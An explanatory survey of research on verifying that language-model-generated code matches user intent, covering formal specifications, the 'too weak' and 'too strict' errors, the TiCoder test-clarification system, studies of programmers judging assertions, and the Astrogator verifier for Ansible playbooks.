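# Checking whether code written by language models does what the user meant

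## What it means for code to match intent

A program that a language model writes from a request in ordinary language can compile, run and pass its tests and still not do what the person wanted. Researchers look for these mismatches in several ways. Some translate the request into logic and prove that the code satisfies it, some check the reasoning behind the code step by step, some turn a written set of rules into automatic checks, and some have another model review the result. All of these approaches assume some definition of what the person wanted, which is hard to give even for a one-line request.

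*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the input `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, one person would expect `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, with one copy of each number, while another would expect `[1, 3, 4]`, with every number that occurs more than once removed. A language model typically answers with one line of Python, `return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, which keeps the first copy of each number. This code is wrong for a user who wanted `[1, 3, 4]`, even though it runs, is idiomatic, and returns the right answer for any list without repeats.

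A short check distinguishes the two readings. The line `assert all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)` requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input, so `[1, 2, 3, 4]` fails because of the 2. An empty result would pass, so Lahiri adds `assert all(x in result for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1)`, which requires the result to include every number that occurs once in the input. Together, the two checks still accept `[1, 1, 3, 4]`, which presumably nobody wants. They also accept `[4, 3, 1]`, which may or may not be fine, because the request doesn't specify an order and the user may never have thought about it.

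*Intent* is the behaviour the user wants. It exists only in the user's mind, and the request expresses part of it. Lahiri uses the term *intent gap* for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. This gap existed long before language models, but Lahiri argues that models widen it because they produce code faster than people can review it, and because the code's fluency makes errors harder to notice.

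A *formal specification* is a description of required behaviour that is precise enough for a machine to check. It can be anything from a single test to a logical formula. Many specifications have two parts, a form that dates back to Tony Hoare's 1969 work on program logic. The *precondition* is what must be true of the inputs before the program runs, and the *postcondition* is what must be true of the result afterwards. The two assertions above make up a postcondition. They have no precondition because any list of integers is a valid input.

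The remove-duplicates example comes from HumanEval, a benchmark of small Python tasks. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* that the programmer's comment allows both readings. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition for each. The one for the keep-one-copy reading only compares the number of distinct values in the input and output, so a program that returns the list unchanged passes.

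A *program verifier* is a tool that tries to prove that code meets its specification on every permitted input. The most common examples are Dafny (a language with its own verifier), Verus (for Rust) and OpenJML (for Java). *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenJML derives *proof obligations* from an annotated program and passes them to a solver. These are logical statements that must be proved before OpenJML accepts the code. For a method that swaps the case of a letter, one obligation might be that if `c` lies between `'a'` and `'z'`, then `c - 'a' + 'A'` lies between `'A'` and `'Z'`. If the solver proves every obligation, the code meets the specification. If it doesn't, the code may still meet it, because solvers fail to prove some true statements. In an example from *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026), Dafny needed a hint to prove that two sequences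 with equal elements are equal.

### From single tests to whole languages

Lahiri arranges specifications in a range from partial to complete. Tests are at the partial end and take little effort to write. For example, the one-line test "`remove_duplicates([1, 2, 3, 2, 4])` returns `[1, 3, 4]`" makes clear that the function should remove every copy of a repeated value rather than keep one. A program that passes this test is right on that input, and one that passes a test suite is right on the finitely many inputs the suite covers.

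Test suites vary in how much of the intended behavior they miss. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 500 real GitHub issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Patches by Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the issues. An auditing model then wrote more tests to find inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the known correct one, and only 58.2% of the issues still had a patch that passed. Because the audit uses the known patch as its standard, a few of these differences may not matter to any user.

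Runtime assertions are conditions that the program checks each time it runs. They cover inputs that no tester thought of, but they slow the program somewhat and report a violation only after it has happened. They show only whether the conditions held in the runs that took place.

Logical contracts, written in languages such as Dafny or Verus, can contain phrases like "for every index" that a computer cannot always evaluate by running them. A program verifier checks the program against these contracts before it runs, and a successful proof covers all permitted inputs.

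Domain-specific languages, which are small notations for one kind of task, are at the far end. A specification written in one is complete enough for a compiler to generate the code from it. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, in which AI agents translate the prose of network standards into a language for binary data formats, and a verified compiler turns the result into parsers in C or Rust. It has produced parsers for 20 standard formats. Nobody has to compare the code with the specification, but if the agents misread the standard, the parser would contain the same mistake.

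Moving along this range tightens the link between code and specification, but does not by itself tighten the link between specification and intent. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) examined Dafny programs that GPT-4 and other models had written together with their specifications, in a dataset that kept only pairs the verifier could prove. The remove-duplicates task called for dropping repeated numbers altogether, but GPT-4's specification kept one copy of each, so the verifier accepted a program that did not do what the task asked.

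### Intent and specification as relations

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, give a formal picture that makes the problem exact. Let $R_I$ be the set of pairs $(x, y)$ such that the user would accept output $y$ on input $x$. Its domain, $\text{dom}(R_I)$, is the set of inputs the user considers valid. A program $p$ does what the user meant if

$$\forall x \in \text{dom}(R_I):\ (x, p(x)) \in R_I.$$

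Let $R_S$ be the corresponding relation for the specification. The precondition fixes its domain, and the postcondition decides which outputs go with each input. When a verifier accepts $p$, it has established

$$\forall x \in \text{dom}(R_S):\ (x, p(x)) \in R_S.$$

$R_I$ does not occur in the second formula. A proof shows that the program stays within $R_S$, and its usefulness depends on how $R_S$ relates to $R_I$. A specification is *faithful* if the two are equal. Agarwal and colleagues take $R_I$ from the text of programming-contest problems, which is reasonable because these problems spell out their inputs and outputs. Ordinary requests are rarely so careful, and their $R_I$ depends on much that the text leaves out.

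A proof that code meets its specification may not carry over to the user's intent, even when $R_S$ lies inside $R_I$, so that the user accepts every pair the specification accepts. Suppose the user wants repeated numbers gone entirely, and the specification has the right postcondition but a precondition that permits only lists without repeats. $R_S$ then lies inside $R_I$, and the `dict.fromkeys` program verifies, but it fails on `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, the kind of list the user had in mind.

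A proof that a program $p$ meets its specification $R_S$ also shows that $p$ matches the user's intent $R_I$ if two conditions hold. First, the specification must cover every input the user considers valid, so $\text{dom}(R_I) \subseteq \text{dom}(R_S)$. Second, on those inputs it must allow only outputs the user would accept. For any valid $x$, the first condition implies $x \in \text{dom}(R_S)$, so the proof gives $(x, p(x)) \in R_S$. By the second condition, this pair is also in $R_I$.

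### Too weak and too strict

A condition is *too weak* if it accepts inputs or outputs the user would reject, and *too strict* if it rejects inputs or outputs the user would accept. Wrong programs pass verification when a precondition is too strict or a postcondition is too weak. The opposite errors block correct programs. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate all four errors with the task of returning the leftmost position of a number `k` in a sorted array, or -1 if `k` is absent.

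A precondition can be too strict. If someone writes "strictly increasing" instead of "sorted", the precondition excludes arrays with repeated values, such as `[10, 20, 20, 20, 30]`. The proof then doesn't cover those arrays, so a program that crashes on them still passes. Ma and colleagues describe this as verifying "on a shrunken domain". In the extreme case, no input satisfies the precondition and every program verifies. Silva and colleagues guard against that by having Dafny try to prove `false`. If it succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other.

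A precondition that is too weak causes false alarms. If the precondition for a binary search checks only the array's length, it allows unsorted arrays, and a correct search will fail to verify because it relies on the order. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) describes the same problem in a function that returns the largest prime factor of `n`. The programmer assumed `n` was greater than 1, but the model-written specification had a postcondition and no precondition, so the checking tool CrossHair reported a bug at `n = 1` in correct code.

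**A postcondition can be too weak**, so that it accepts wrong answers. In the array above, the leftmost position holding 20 is 1, but a postcondition that allows any position holding `k` also accepts 3 for `k = 20`. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting specification that requires only increasing order, which a program can satisfy by always returning an empty list. In an example from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), the task is to return the maximum of a list, but the postcondition requires only a non-negative number, so a program that returns 0 for `[5, 3, 7]` passes verification.

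Specifications this loose are common. Silva and colleagues examined 3,910 verified Dafny methods from two benchmark collections and found that 3,323 had a specification allowing more than one output for some input. For most of these, their tool found a second program that verifies against the same specification but gives a different answer. One method computes how many rungs to add to a ladder, and its postcondition requires only that the number not be negative. With a single rung at height 463 and a reach of 1, the original program returns 462 and the substitute returns 0.

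Silva and colleagues call a specification weak whenever it allows two outputs for the same input, whatever the user meant, so the count doesn't measure how often specifications are wrong. A remove-duplicates specification that leaves the order free would count as weak even if the user doesn't care about order. A specification based on a misreading of the request would still count as strong if it allowed only one output for each input.

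A postcondition is too strict when it rejects correct outputs. For example, if it accepts only positions where `k` occurs, it rejects -1, and no program can satisfy it when `k` is absent. This failure is at least easy to notice. The problem is worse when the postcondition also accepts wrong outputs, which happens whenever the model misreads what the user wanted. GPT-4's remove-duplicates specification accepts the wrong output `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and rejects the correct one, `[1, 3, 4]`, so a model that revised its code until the proof succeeded would move away from the program the user wanted.

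A single specification can also have a precondition that is too strict and a postcondition that is too weak. Misu and colleagues show a model-written example for the case-swapping method mentioned earlier. Its precondition admits only characters from `'A'` to `'z'`, which excludes `'+'` and `'~'`, although the method should return those unchanged. Its postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become *some* capital letter, and it doesn't constrain the result for any other character. OpenJML accepted the specification, and a reader who saw only "verified" would not know about either error.

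### "Sound" and "complete"

Much of the literature describes these errors with the words "sound" and "complete", but papers define them differently. In both of Lahiri's papers, a specification is sound if it does not reject correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues reverse the terms, calling a specification sound if it accepts only what the user would accept, and complete if it accepts everything the user would. A postcondition that accepts correct behaviour but is also satisfied by wrongly returning 0 is therefore sound but incomplete for Lahiri, and unsound but complete for Agarwal and colleagues.

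Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, use "sound" as Agarwal and colleagues do for postconditions, but in the opposite way for preconditions. They judge a specification by which programs it lets through. A precondition that is too strict lets through programs that fail on the excluded inputs, so they call it unsound. Richter and Wehrheim call a contract sound if every violation it reports is a real bug.

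| Error | Lahiri | Agarwal and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Richter and Wehrheim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition too weak | not defined | unsound | incomplete | unsound |
| Precondition too strict | not defined | incomplete | unsound | incomplete |
| Postcondition too weak | incomplete | unsound | unsound | incomplete |
| Postcondition too strict | unsound | incomplete | incomplete | unsound |

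The meaning of "faithful" also varies between sources. Ma and colleagues use it only for a specification that covers every function the task touches, and they treat errors within a function separately. From here on, "too weak", "too strict" and "faithful" have the meanings given above, even where a source's terms differ.

### What the user still has to trust

With formal proof, the user has to trust the translation from request to specification. Lahiri's 2024 paper points out that no algorithm can confirm this translation is correct, because the request is informal, and Amster and colleagues note that the verifier is never given the request. Ma and colleagues have some evidence of how much this step matters. When they gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct formal specification, it resolved between 94.0% and 96.2% of the issues, depending on the verifier. When it had to write its own, it resolved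 between 83.8% and 85.6%, about the same as the 85.0% it resolved without a specification. Part of the advantage of the correct specification is that it shows where to edit, but with that information alone the model resolved only 88.2%.

Trusting a proof also means trusting the verifier and whatever the proof assumes about existing code. The verifier is easier to check than the translation of the user's intent into a formal specification. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes Velvet, a verifier built inside the proof assistant Lean. Lean has checked the theorem that a program meets its specification if the proof obligations Velvet generates are proved. No such theorem is available for the translation, so someone has to ask the user, as the system TiCoder does by proposing tests.

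A *step-wise verifier* judges intermediate steps, such as a claim in an argument, a single function or an action by an agent. Its user has to trust that it judges each step correctly and that the steps together satisfy the request. An argument that starts from "keep one copy of each number" can be valid at every step and still end in the wrong program if the user meant something else.

Some checks start from a *policy*, a written set of rules for a task. The user has to trust that the rules cover what matters, because the checks don't test anything the policy leaves out. Translating each rule into a check can also introduce errors.

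A *critique* is a language model's judgement of code or reasoning, given without a proof. The reviewing model can read the request, so it may catch a misreading that no verifier could, but the user has to trust its judgement. Amster and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 requirements side by side with Dafny specifications and asked whether they matched. It marked 20% of the faithful specifications as mismatches and missed a quarter of the mismatches made by altering the requirement. The researchers suspect that reading the request biases the reviewer, so that a model that has just read "sort a list" is primed to interpret the specification as describing sorting.

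## Asking the user to approve tests and assertions (TiCoder)

Only users know what they meant the code to do, so the most direct way to check a specification is to show it to them. This works if users have only a few questions to answer and answer them correctly. TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research, asks users about tests. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) described the first version, which used Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code.

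### How TiCoder chooses its questions

The user gives a description of a function and its header. The generating model then samples many programs and many tests (100 and 50 in the experiments). Each test pairs an input with an expected output. Some of these outputs are wrong, because the model has only the same ambiguous description to work from. TiCoder runs every test on every program and gives each test $t$ the score

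$$s(t) = \frac{\min(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}{\max(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}$$

Here $G_t^+$ is the set of programs that pass the test, and $G_t^-$ is the set of programs that return a different output. Programs that crash are in neither set. The score is 1 when the programs split evenly, so that either answer from the user removes half of them, and 0 when they all fall in one set, so that the user's answer can't separate them.

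TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score. If the user answers "yes", TiCoder removes every program that fails the test. If the answer is "no", it removes every program that passes, and if the answer is "undefined", it removes nothing. TiCoder then ranks the remaining programs by how many of the generated tests they pass, and shows the user another test. After a fixed number of questions, the user gets the ranked programs and the approved tests, which are also useful for checking later changes to the code.

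Lahiri illustrates the dialogue with the request "Find the shared elements from two lists" and two tests:

1. `common([1,2,3],[2,3,4]) == [2,3]`
2. `common([1,2,2],[2,2,3]) == [2,2]`

Suppose the model has sampled three programs for this request.

| Program | Output on the input of test 1 | Output on the input of test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| `sorted(set(a) & set(b))` | `[2,3]` | `[2]` |
| `[x for x in a if x in b]` | `[2,3]` | `[2,2]` |
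| `sorted(set(a + b))` | `[1,2,3,4]` | `[1,2,3]` |

Two of the three programs pass test 1, and one passes test 2. Both tests therefore score 1/2, and either could come first. The user answers "yes" to test 1. This removes the third program, which merges the lists instead of intersecting them. Test 2 now splits the remaining two programs evenly and scores 1. The user answers "no" to test 2 because 2 should appear only once, and this removes the second program.

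The request is still ambiguous. A program that returns the shared elements without repeats, but in the order of the first list, would be consistent with both answers. To distinguish it from the sorted version, TiCoder would need a test such as `common([3,1],[1,3]) == [1,3]`. Answering "no" also rules out `[2,2]` but doesn't give the correct output. In a second variant of TiCoder, a user who rejects a test can type in the correct output.

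The user can answer "undefined" when a test has no right answer, such as one that expects the square root of -4 to be -2 when the user never meant the function to accept negative numbers. Such a test violates the function's precondition, and asking about it can waste a question. On one benchmark task, the highest-scoring test called a function on an empty list. Eight programs passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The reference solution also crashed, so the answer was "undefined" and TiCoder removed no programs.

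TiCoder only selects among the programs it has sampled, so if none of them is correct, the user's answers can't lead to a correct program. It also detects ambiguity only where the programs disagree. If every sampled program for the remove-duplicates request keeps one copy of each number, a test that would expose the misreading gets a score of 0 and goes to the bottom of the list.

### Benchmark results from 2022 to 2024

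Lahiri and colleagues ran TiCoder on HumanEval and on MBPP, a similar collection of short Python tasks. Asking people about hundreds of tasks would have cost too much, so they used each task's reference solution to answer in place of a user. On MBPP, a single program from Codex passed the hidden tests 48.2% of the time. With TiCoder, the top-ranked program passed 70.7% of the time after one answer and 85.9% after five. On HumanEval, the figures were 30.5%, 55.3% and 84.5%.

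The choice of which tests to ask about mattered a lot. When TiCoder picked tests at random, it reached only 71.9% on MBPP and 57.8% on HumanEval after five answers. Some of the gain probably comes from ranking programs by tests, which doesn't need a user. CodeT, which ranks programs this way without asking the user anything, reached 58.5% on HumanEval, more than TiCoder reached with one question.

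Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, repeated the experiment with seven models. For the stronger models, most of the benefit came from the first question. A version of GPT-4 rose from 67.1% to 81.6% on MBPP after one question, and to 83.7% after five. Putting all the benchmark's tests in the prompt instead gave 80.9%. The abstract reports an average gain of 46 percentage points after five questions, but the average in the paper's results table is about 33.5, even in the variant where the simulated user corrects wrong outputs.

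These numbers are upper bounds, because checking tests against the reference solution never gives a wrong verdict. The models are also long out of date, but ambiguous requests still cause bugs in newer ones. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 200 bugs each from Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on a set of harder Python tasks. More than four in five were visible in a plain-language description of what the code did. Of those, 44% to 47% arose because the request left something open and the model filled it in with a plausible guess.

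### The study with programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder on 15 people. The study lists six participants from industry and nine from academia, although Lahiri later described them as professional developers. Each participant did three tasks, each with a different assistant. Every task came with five programs, four of which had bugs that GPT-3.5 had produced, and the participant had to say which program, if any, was right.

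The plain assistant showed all five programs. The second assistant asked the participant to accept or reject two tests, then showed only the programs consistent with those answers. The third assistant hid the expected outputs of the same two tests and asked the participant to supply them.

| Measure | Plain list | Judge two tests | Supply two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluations | 40% | 84% | 64% |
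| Reported cognitive load (0 to 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Mean time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the rise to 64% is not. Cognitive load fell significantly with both versions of TiCoder, but the differences in time could be due to chance.

This is good evidence that well-chosen tests help people, but the study was small, with each column based on 15 answers. The researchers also selected tests that each caught one or two of the faulty programs, so participants who judged them correctly had three or four programs left to read instead of five. Questions in real use will sometimes be less helpful, like the one about the empty list.

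### From tests to postconditions

An approved postcondition would cover every input, rather than the single input that a test covers. Lahiri and colleagues noted that users could be asked the same yes-or-no question about a postcondition. Endres and colleagues then measured whether models write postconditions worth asking about, using HumanEval problems with test sets enlarged to about 775 inputs per problem.

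They counted a postcondition as correct if the reference solution satisfied it on every test input. A postcondition that fails this check is too strict. To find out whether a correct postcondition was too weak, they measured the share of *mutants* that violated it on at least one test input. A mutant is usually a copy of a program with a deliberate fault, but here GPT-3.5 wrote the mutants as whole programs. Some were attempts at a correct program that failed the tests, and others contained errors GPT-3.5 was told to include.

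When prompted to capture the function's behaviour in full, GPT-4 wrote correct postconditions 63% of the time, and the correct ones caught 85% of the mutants on average. When prompted for something simpler, it was correct 77% of the time, but the correct postconditions caught only 52% of the mutants. Nearly half of the simpler ones that the researchers classified by hand included a check on the type of the result, such as whether it is an integer. Postconditions with type checks caught 27% of mutants on average, compared with 89% for those that stated a numerical equality.

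For their better-known result, Endres and colleagues used 525 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of historical bugs from large Java projects. They had GPT-4 and StarChat, a smaller open model, write postconditions for the affected functions, mostly from the comments in the code. They counted a bug as caught if a postcondition held in every test of the repaired code and failed in at least one test of the buggy code. In one case, the comment described a parameter as the number of characters per line, and GPT-4's postcondition required every line to be at most that long. The buggy code indented later lines, which made them too long.

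Two models, each given two prompts, wrote ten postconditions per function for each prompt. Together these postconditions caught 64 of the 525 bugs, or about one in eight. The best single combination, GPT-4 with the buggy code in its prompt, caught 47, or 9%. An earlier neural tool, TOGA, caught 42, only five of which were among the 64.

GPT-4 caught more bugs here when shown the buggy code; without it, the model caught 35. But seeing the code can also lead a model to describe what the code does instead of what it should do. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found this with newer models. Only a small share of their specifications would have let an incorrect program pass verification. Of the GPT-5.4-mini specifications that would have done so, in one setting 17 followed the faulty code and 12 were merely too weak, and in another 21 followed the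 code and 13 were too weak. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, reports the same weakness in generated tests.

In the Defects4J experiment, a postcondition counted as correct if it held on the repaired code. Even in the best setting, a single postcondition from GPT-4 was correct only 39% of the time. Someone who has just asked for new code has no repaired version to compare with, so they have to read the postconditions to tell which are correct.

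### How well programmers judge assertions

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether people can do this. They recruited 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. The study used 26 HumanEval functions, each with one correct and one incorrect postcondition from Endres and colleagues' data. Each participant saw ten items, each containing a function with its description, a postcondition and, in most cases, an English comment explaining the postcondition. Participants could assume that the code was right, and had to say whether the postcondition described it correctly.

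Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions as correct, but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not they were right. Catching an incorrect postcondition took 123 seconds on average, and wrongly accepting one took 97. Neither programming experience nor practice in writing assertions predicted who did well.

Comments explaining the postconditions didn't help overall. Even comments that matched the postcondition exactly brought no significant improvement over having no comment. Participants did worse with comments that left out part of the postcondition than with exact ones, yet were more confident than with no comment (4.25 versus 3.99). The researchers had registered their hypotheses about comments in advance. The gap between correct and incorrect postconditions surprised them, so that analysis is exploratory, though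 the effect is large.

One of the functions, `has_close_elements`, takes a list of numbers and a threshold and reports whether any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. With `ret` as the function's result, a model wrote an assertion equivalent to this one:

`assert not ret or any(i != j and abs(i - j) < threshold for i in numbers for j in numbers)`

The assertion is wrong in two ways, although it reads like a translation of the description. It requires some pair of different elements to be closer than the threshold whenever the result is true. It is too strict because `i` and `j` are values rather than positions, so `i != j` skips pairs of equal numbers. For the list `[1.0, 1.0]` and a threshold of 0.5, the right answer is true, since the distance between the numbers is 0, but the assertion finds no pair to compare and rejects that answer. It is also too weak because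 it checks nothing when the result is false, so a program that always returns false passes. Only 17.6% of participants recognised the incorrect assertion for this function.

Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while they judged such items. Participants commonly matched each part of the description to a part of the assertion. This works when a part is missing. For example, participants noticed that one assertion left out a required check that the inputs are integers. In `has_close_elements`, the phrase about two numbers does have a matching part in the code, and it looks right. That part is `i != j`, which a programmer would also write if `i` and `j` were positions rather than the numbers themselves. Finding the error requires considering a list with a repeated number, but participants mostly worked through failing examples to confirm errors they already suspected.

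For the 49% figure, a postcondition counted as incorrect only if it was too strict, meaning that it rejected some right output. One that was too weak counted as correct, even though weak postconditions let wrong programs through. Participants also rated how completely each postcondition captured the function, and for the correct ones, these ratings had a correlation of 0.18 with the share of mutants caught. The researchers take this as a sign that developers have an intuitive sense of completeness, but with a correlation that low, the ratings wouldn't help much in deciding whether to approve a particular postcondition.

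At these rates, approval adds little. Of GPT-4's simpler postconditions, 77% were correct. If users accepted 73.9% of the correct ones and 51% of the incorrect ones, about 83% of those they approved would be correct. This estimate is crude because the experiment left out trivial assertions and those with syntax errors. The problem extends beyond Python assertions to systems that ask the user to confirm a formal query, since they rely on the same kind of judgement.

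In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated generated specifications for C code about as highly as the reference ones, but the study didn't test whether the students could spot a wrong one. Such ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, since confidence had little to do with accuracy in the larger experiment.

### Whether concrete tests are easier to judge

There is some reason to expect that they are, because a test gives the user an example from the start and doesn't require them to read any logic. The experiment by Kaufman and colleagues also included the function that returns the shared elements of two lists, and only 10% of participants recognised its incorrect assertion. For the lists `[1,1,2]` and `[1,4]`, that assertion rejects the right answer, `[1]`, because it requires both copies of the 1 from the first list. As a test, the same mistake would be `common([1,1,2],[1,4]) == [1,1]`,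 which is close to the test the user rejects in the TiCoder dialogue.

Participants in the study by Fakhoury and colleagues mostly judged tests well. In one task, the function had to accept two groups of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, and both tests had wrong expected outputs. One expected the function to accept `"Hello_world"`, despite the capital H. Everyone who was asked to accept or reject these tests rejected them.

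Another task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For `[1,2,4,6]` the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with the output 0 accepted it, but when the assistant hid the output, half of the participants answered 3, presumably because they started counting from the first number in the list. The researchers note that if the model had proposed 3, some participants might have accepted that too. Such mistakes are serious because a wrong "yes" or "no" removes every correct program.

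Other tests are hard for anyone to judge. Yuan and colleagues point out that data-analysis programs often produce statistical outputs that depend on the data, so a person can't easily tell from an example whether they are right. They also object that tests cover only sampled behaviour and can miss corner cases. Their system shows the user a structured English description of the code and asks about the suspicious lines. With both GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, it produced more correct programs than TiCoder, although in most of that comparison the user was simulated by a model with access to the reference solution.

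Neither study of programmers had similar people judge the same mistakes in both tests and assertions. Fakhoury and colleagues used six tests in all, and never showed the tempting wrong answer in the missing-number task. Kaufman and colleagues used assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models' mistakes may be easier or harder to see.

In both studies, the researchers also decided what the code should do. One study gave participants a task description and let them ask questions about it, and the other gave them a description and code they could assume was right. People judging tests of their own request might do better, because they know what they want the program for. But they might do worse on points they have never considered, such as the order of the shared elements, where they could approve whichever output they see first.

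## Translating a request into a readable formal language (Astrogator)

A system can show the user a specification instead of tests or assertions, written in a formal language so close to English that a non-programmer can read it. Astrogator, a research system, takes this approach for scripts that language models write to administer computers.

The scripts are written in Ansible, a widely used language for configuring machines. An Ansible program, or playbook, is a list of tasks. Each task calls a module, a ready-made operation such as copying a file, adding a user or installing a package. The playbook runs from one machine, the controller, and changes others, the remote systems.

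This kind of work is hard to test reliably. Suppose the request is to install numpy, a Python library for numerical computing. The obvious test, running `import numpy`, can pass even when the library isn't installed, because Python will also import a file called `numpy.py` from the current directory.

### From request to verdict

Astrogator's designers envisage these steps:

1. The user describes the task in ordinary language.
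2. A language model translates the description into a *formal query*.
3. The user reads the query and confirms that it matches what they meant.
4. The generating model writes a playbook.
5. A symbolic interpreter works out what the query and the playbook would each do to a machine, without running either.
6. The verifier compares the two. It accepts or rejects the playbook, and lists anything the playbook does or relies on that the query doesn't mention, so that the user can object.

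The designers have built the query language, the interpreter and the verifier, but not the translation from requests into queries. In their experiments, they wrote the queries by hand, and the model generating the code was given only the ordinary-language description.

A request to install numpy on Debian and Red Hat, two families of Linux systems, becomes the query `if os is Debian based or os is RedHat based then install numpy`. The query language gives fixed meanings to the conditions and to verbs such as "install", "copy" and "delete".

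The word "numpy" in this query refers to the library, not to a package name. On Debian the package is `python3-numpy`, which many users don't know, so they might well approve a query that gave the name as `numpy`. Astrogator avoids this with a hand-compiled knowledge base of package names for each operating system, locations of common configuration files and similar facts. Users then have to confirm only what they can be expected to know. The models in the experiment wrote 60 playbooks for this request, all of them wrong, and the verifier rejected every one.

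### Why the query is deliberately too weak

Let $U$ be the set of programs the user would accept. No tool can test whether a program $p$ is in $U$. A query $s$ defines the set $P(s)$ of all programs that satisfy it, and the verifier can test whether $p$ is in $P(s)$. The designers expect $P(s)$ to be larger than $U$ because the query deliberately leaves details open, which makes it too weak in the sense used earlier.

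They have a good reason for this. When they asked models for a playbook that copies a code repository with the tool git, some playbooks simply used git, while others installed it first. Playbooks that don't install git fail on a machine without it, and those that do are a problem for a user who can't give Ansible administrator rights. To settle the matter in the query, the user would have to know in advance that installing git was an issue and mention it.

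Astrogator therefore looks for the open details after the playbook exists. If $p$ is in $P(s)$, the verifier computes the difference $p \setminus s$, which describes the details that the playbook specifies and the query leaves open. For the git example, the difference might include "git must already be installed" or "the playbook installs git". The user then has to answer a concrete question about one playbook instead of anticipating every way a playbook could go wrong.

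### One request from start to finish

One test request is to copy the file `/scratch/file.txt` to `/home/user/data.txt`. The designers meant both paths to be on the remote system. Their query is almost the same sentence: `copy file from "/scratch/file.txt" to "/home/user/data.txt"`.

A playbook for this request might contain the following task:

```yaml
- ansible.builtin.copy:
    src: /scratch/file.txt
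    dest: /home/user/data.txt
```

The playbook looks right but omits `remote_src: true`, so Ansible's copy module would take the source file from the controller. The playbook would then put the wrong file on the remote system, or fail if the controller has no such file.

The interpreter starts out knowing nothing about either machine. When the program reads a value, such as the contents of a file, the interpreter introduces a symbol for it. When the program checks whether a file exists, the interpreter follows both possibilities. The result is a list of cases, each with the conditions it starts from and the changes it makes. In simplified form, these are the cases that matter here:

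| | Query | Playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Starting condition | The remote system has `/scratch/file.txt`, with contents $c$ | The controller has `/scratch/file.txt`, with contents $d$ |
| Change | `/home/user/data.txt` on the remote system now has contents $c$ | `/home/user/data.txt` on the remote system now has contents $d$ |

For each case of the query, the verifier looks for a case of the playbook that makes every change the query requires and whose starting conditions don't contradict the query's. To get a match, it may choose values for the playbook's symbols but not for the query's. A playbook that wrote fixed text into `data.txt` would therefore fail, because $c$ could be anything.

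The faulty playbook passes because the query doesn't rule out a file on the controller, and if $d$ equals $c$, the changes are the same. The playbook therefore works provided the controller holds an identical copy of the file. The verifier reports the file on the controller as an extra assumption, and a user who reads the report can say that no such file exists.

The verifier accepted 49 of the 60 playbooks for this request, although none was correct. The verdict alone was close to useless here, but the list of assumptions was useful. When Astrogator's designers asked six models to copy a file from one path to another, every program copied it from the controller. TiCoder would have had trouble with the same request because it relies on programs disagreeing. Astrogator compares each playbook with the query, so it can report the assumption even when all the playbooks share it.

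### How often the verdict was right

The full experiment had 21 requests, most of them based on questions from programming forums. Six models each wrote ten playbooks per request, for a total of 1,260. Five of the models were small open ones with 3 to 15 billion parameters, and the sixth was GPT-4. The designers checked whether the playbooks were correct by running them on virtual machines with three versions of Linux, resetting the machines after every run. They couldn't run the playbooks for one request, so they inspected those by hand.

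| | Accepted by Astrogator | Rejected by Astrogator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct playbooks | 277 (83%) | 57 | 334 |
| Incorrect playbooks | 70 | 856 (92%) | 926 |

About 80% of the accepted playbooks were correct, compared with 27% of all playbooks. That is a large improvement, but one wrong playbook in every five accepted is a high error rate for a system meant to give formal guarantees.

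The 92% figure also includes many easy cases. Of the 926 incorrect playbooks, 643 had syntax errors, stopped with an error when run, or never finished, so running them on a spare machine would have exposed most of them. The remaining 283 ran but did the wrong thing, or failed the manual inspection. Even if all 70 playbooks that Astrogator wrongly accepted were among these 283, it caught the other 213, or 75%. This lower bound is probably more relevant to current models, which write far fewer scripts that crash.

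Of the 57 correct playbooks that Astrogator rejected, 18 used features it doesn't support. It rejected the other 39 because it allowed only one answer where several were correct. For example, when the request was to set an environment variable permanently, Astrogator required the line `LC_ALL=C` in a configuration file and rejected playbooks that wrote `LC_ALL="C"`, which has the same effect. It also rejected a valid repository address for not ending in `.git`. In these cases the query was too strict, but the user couldn't have known that from its wording. The designers propose letting the knowledge base return several acceptable values.

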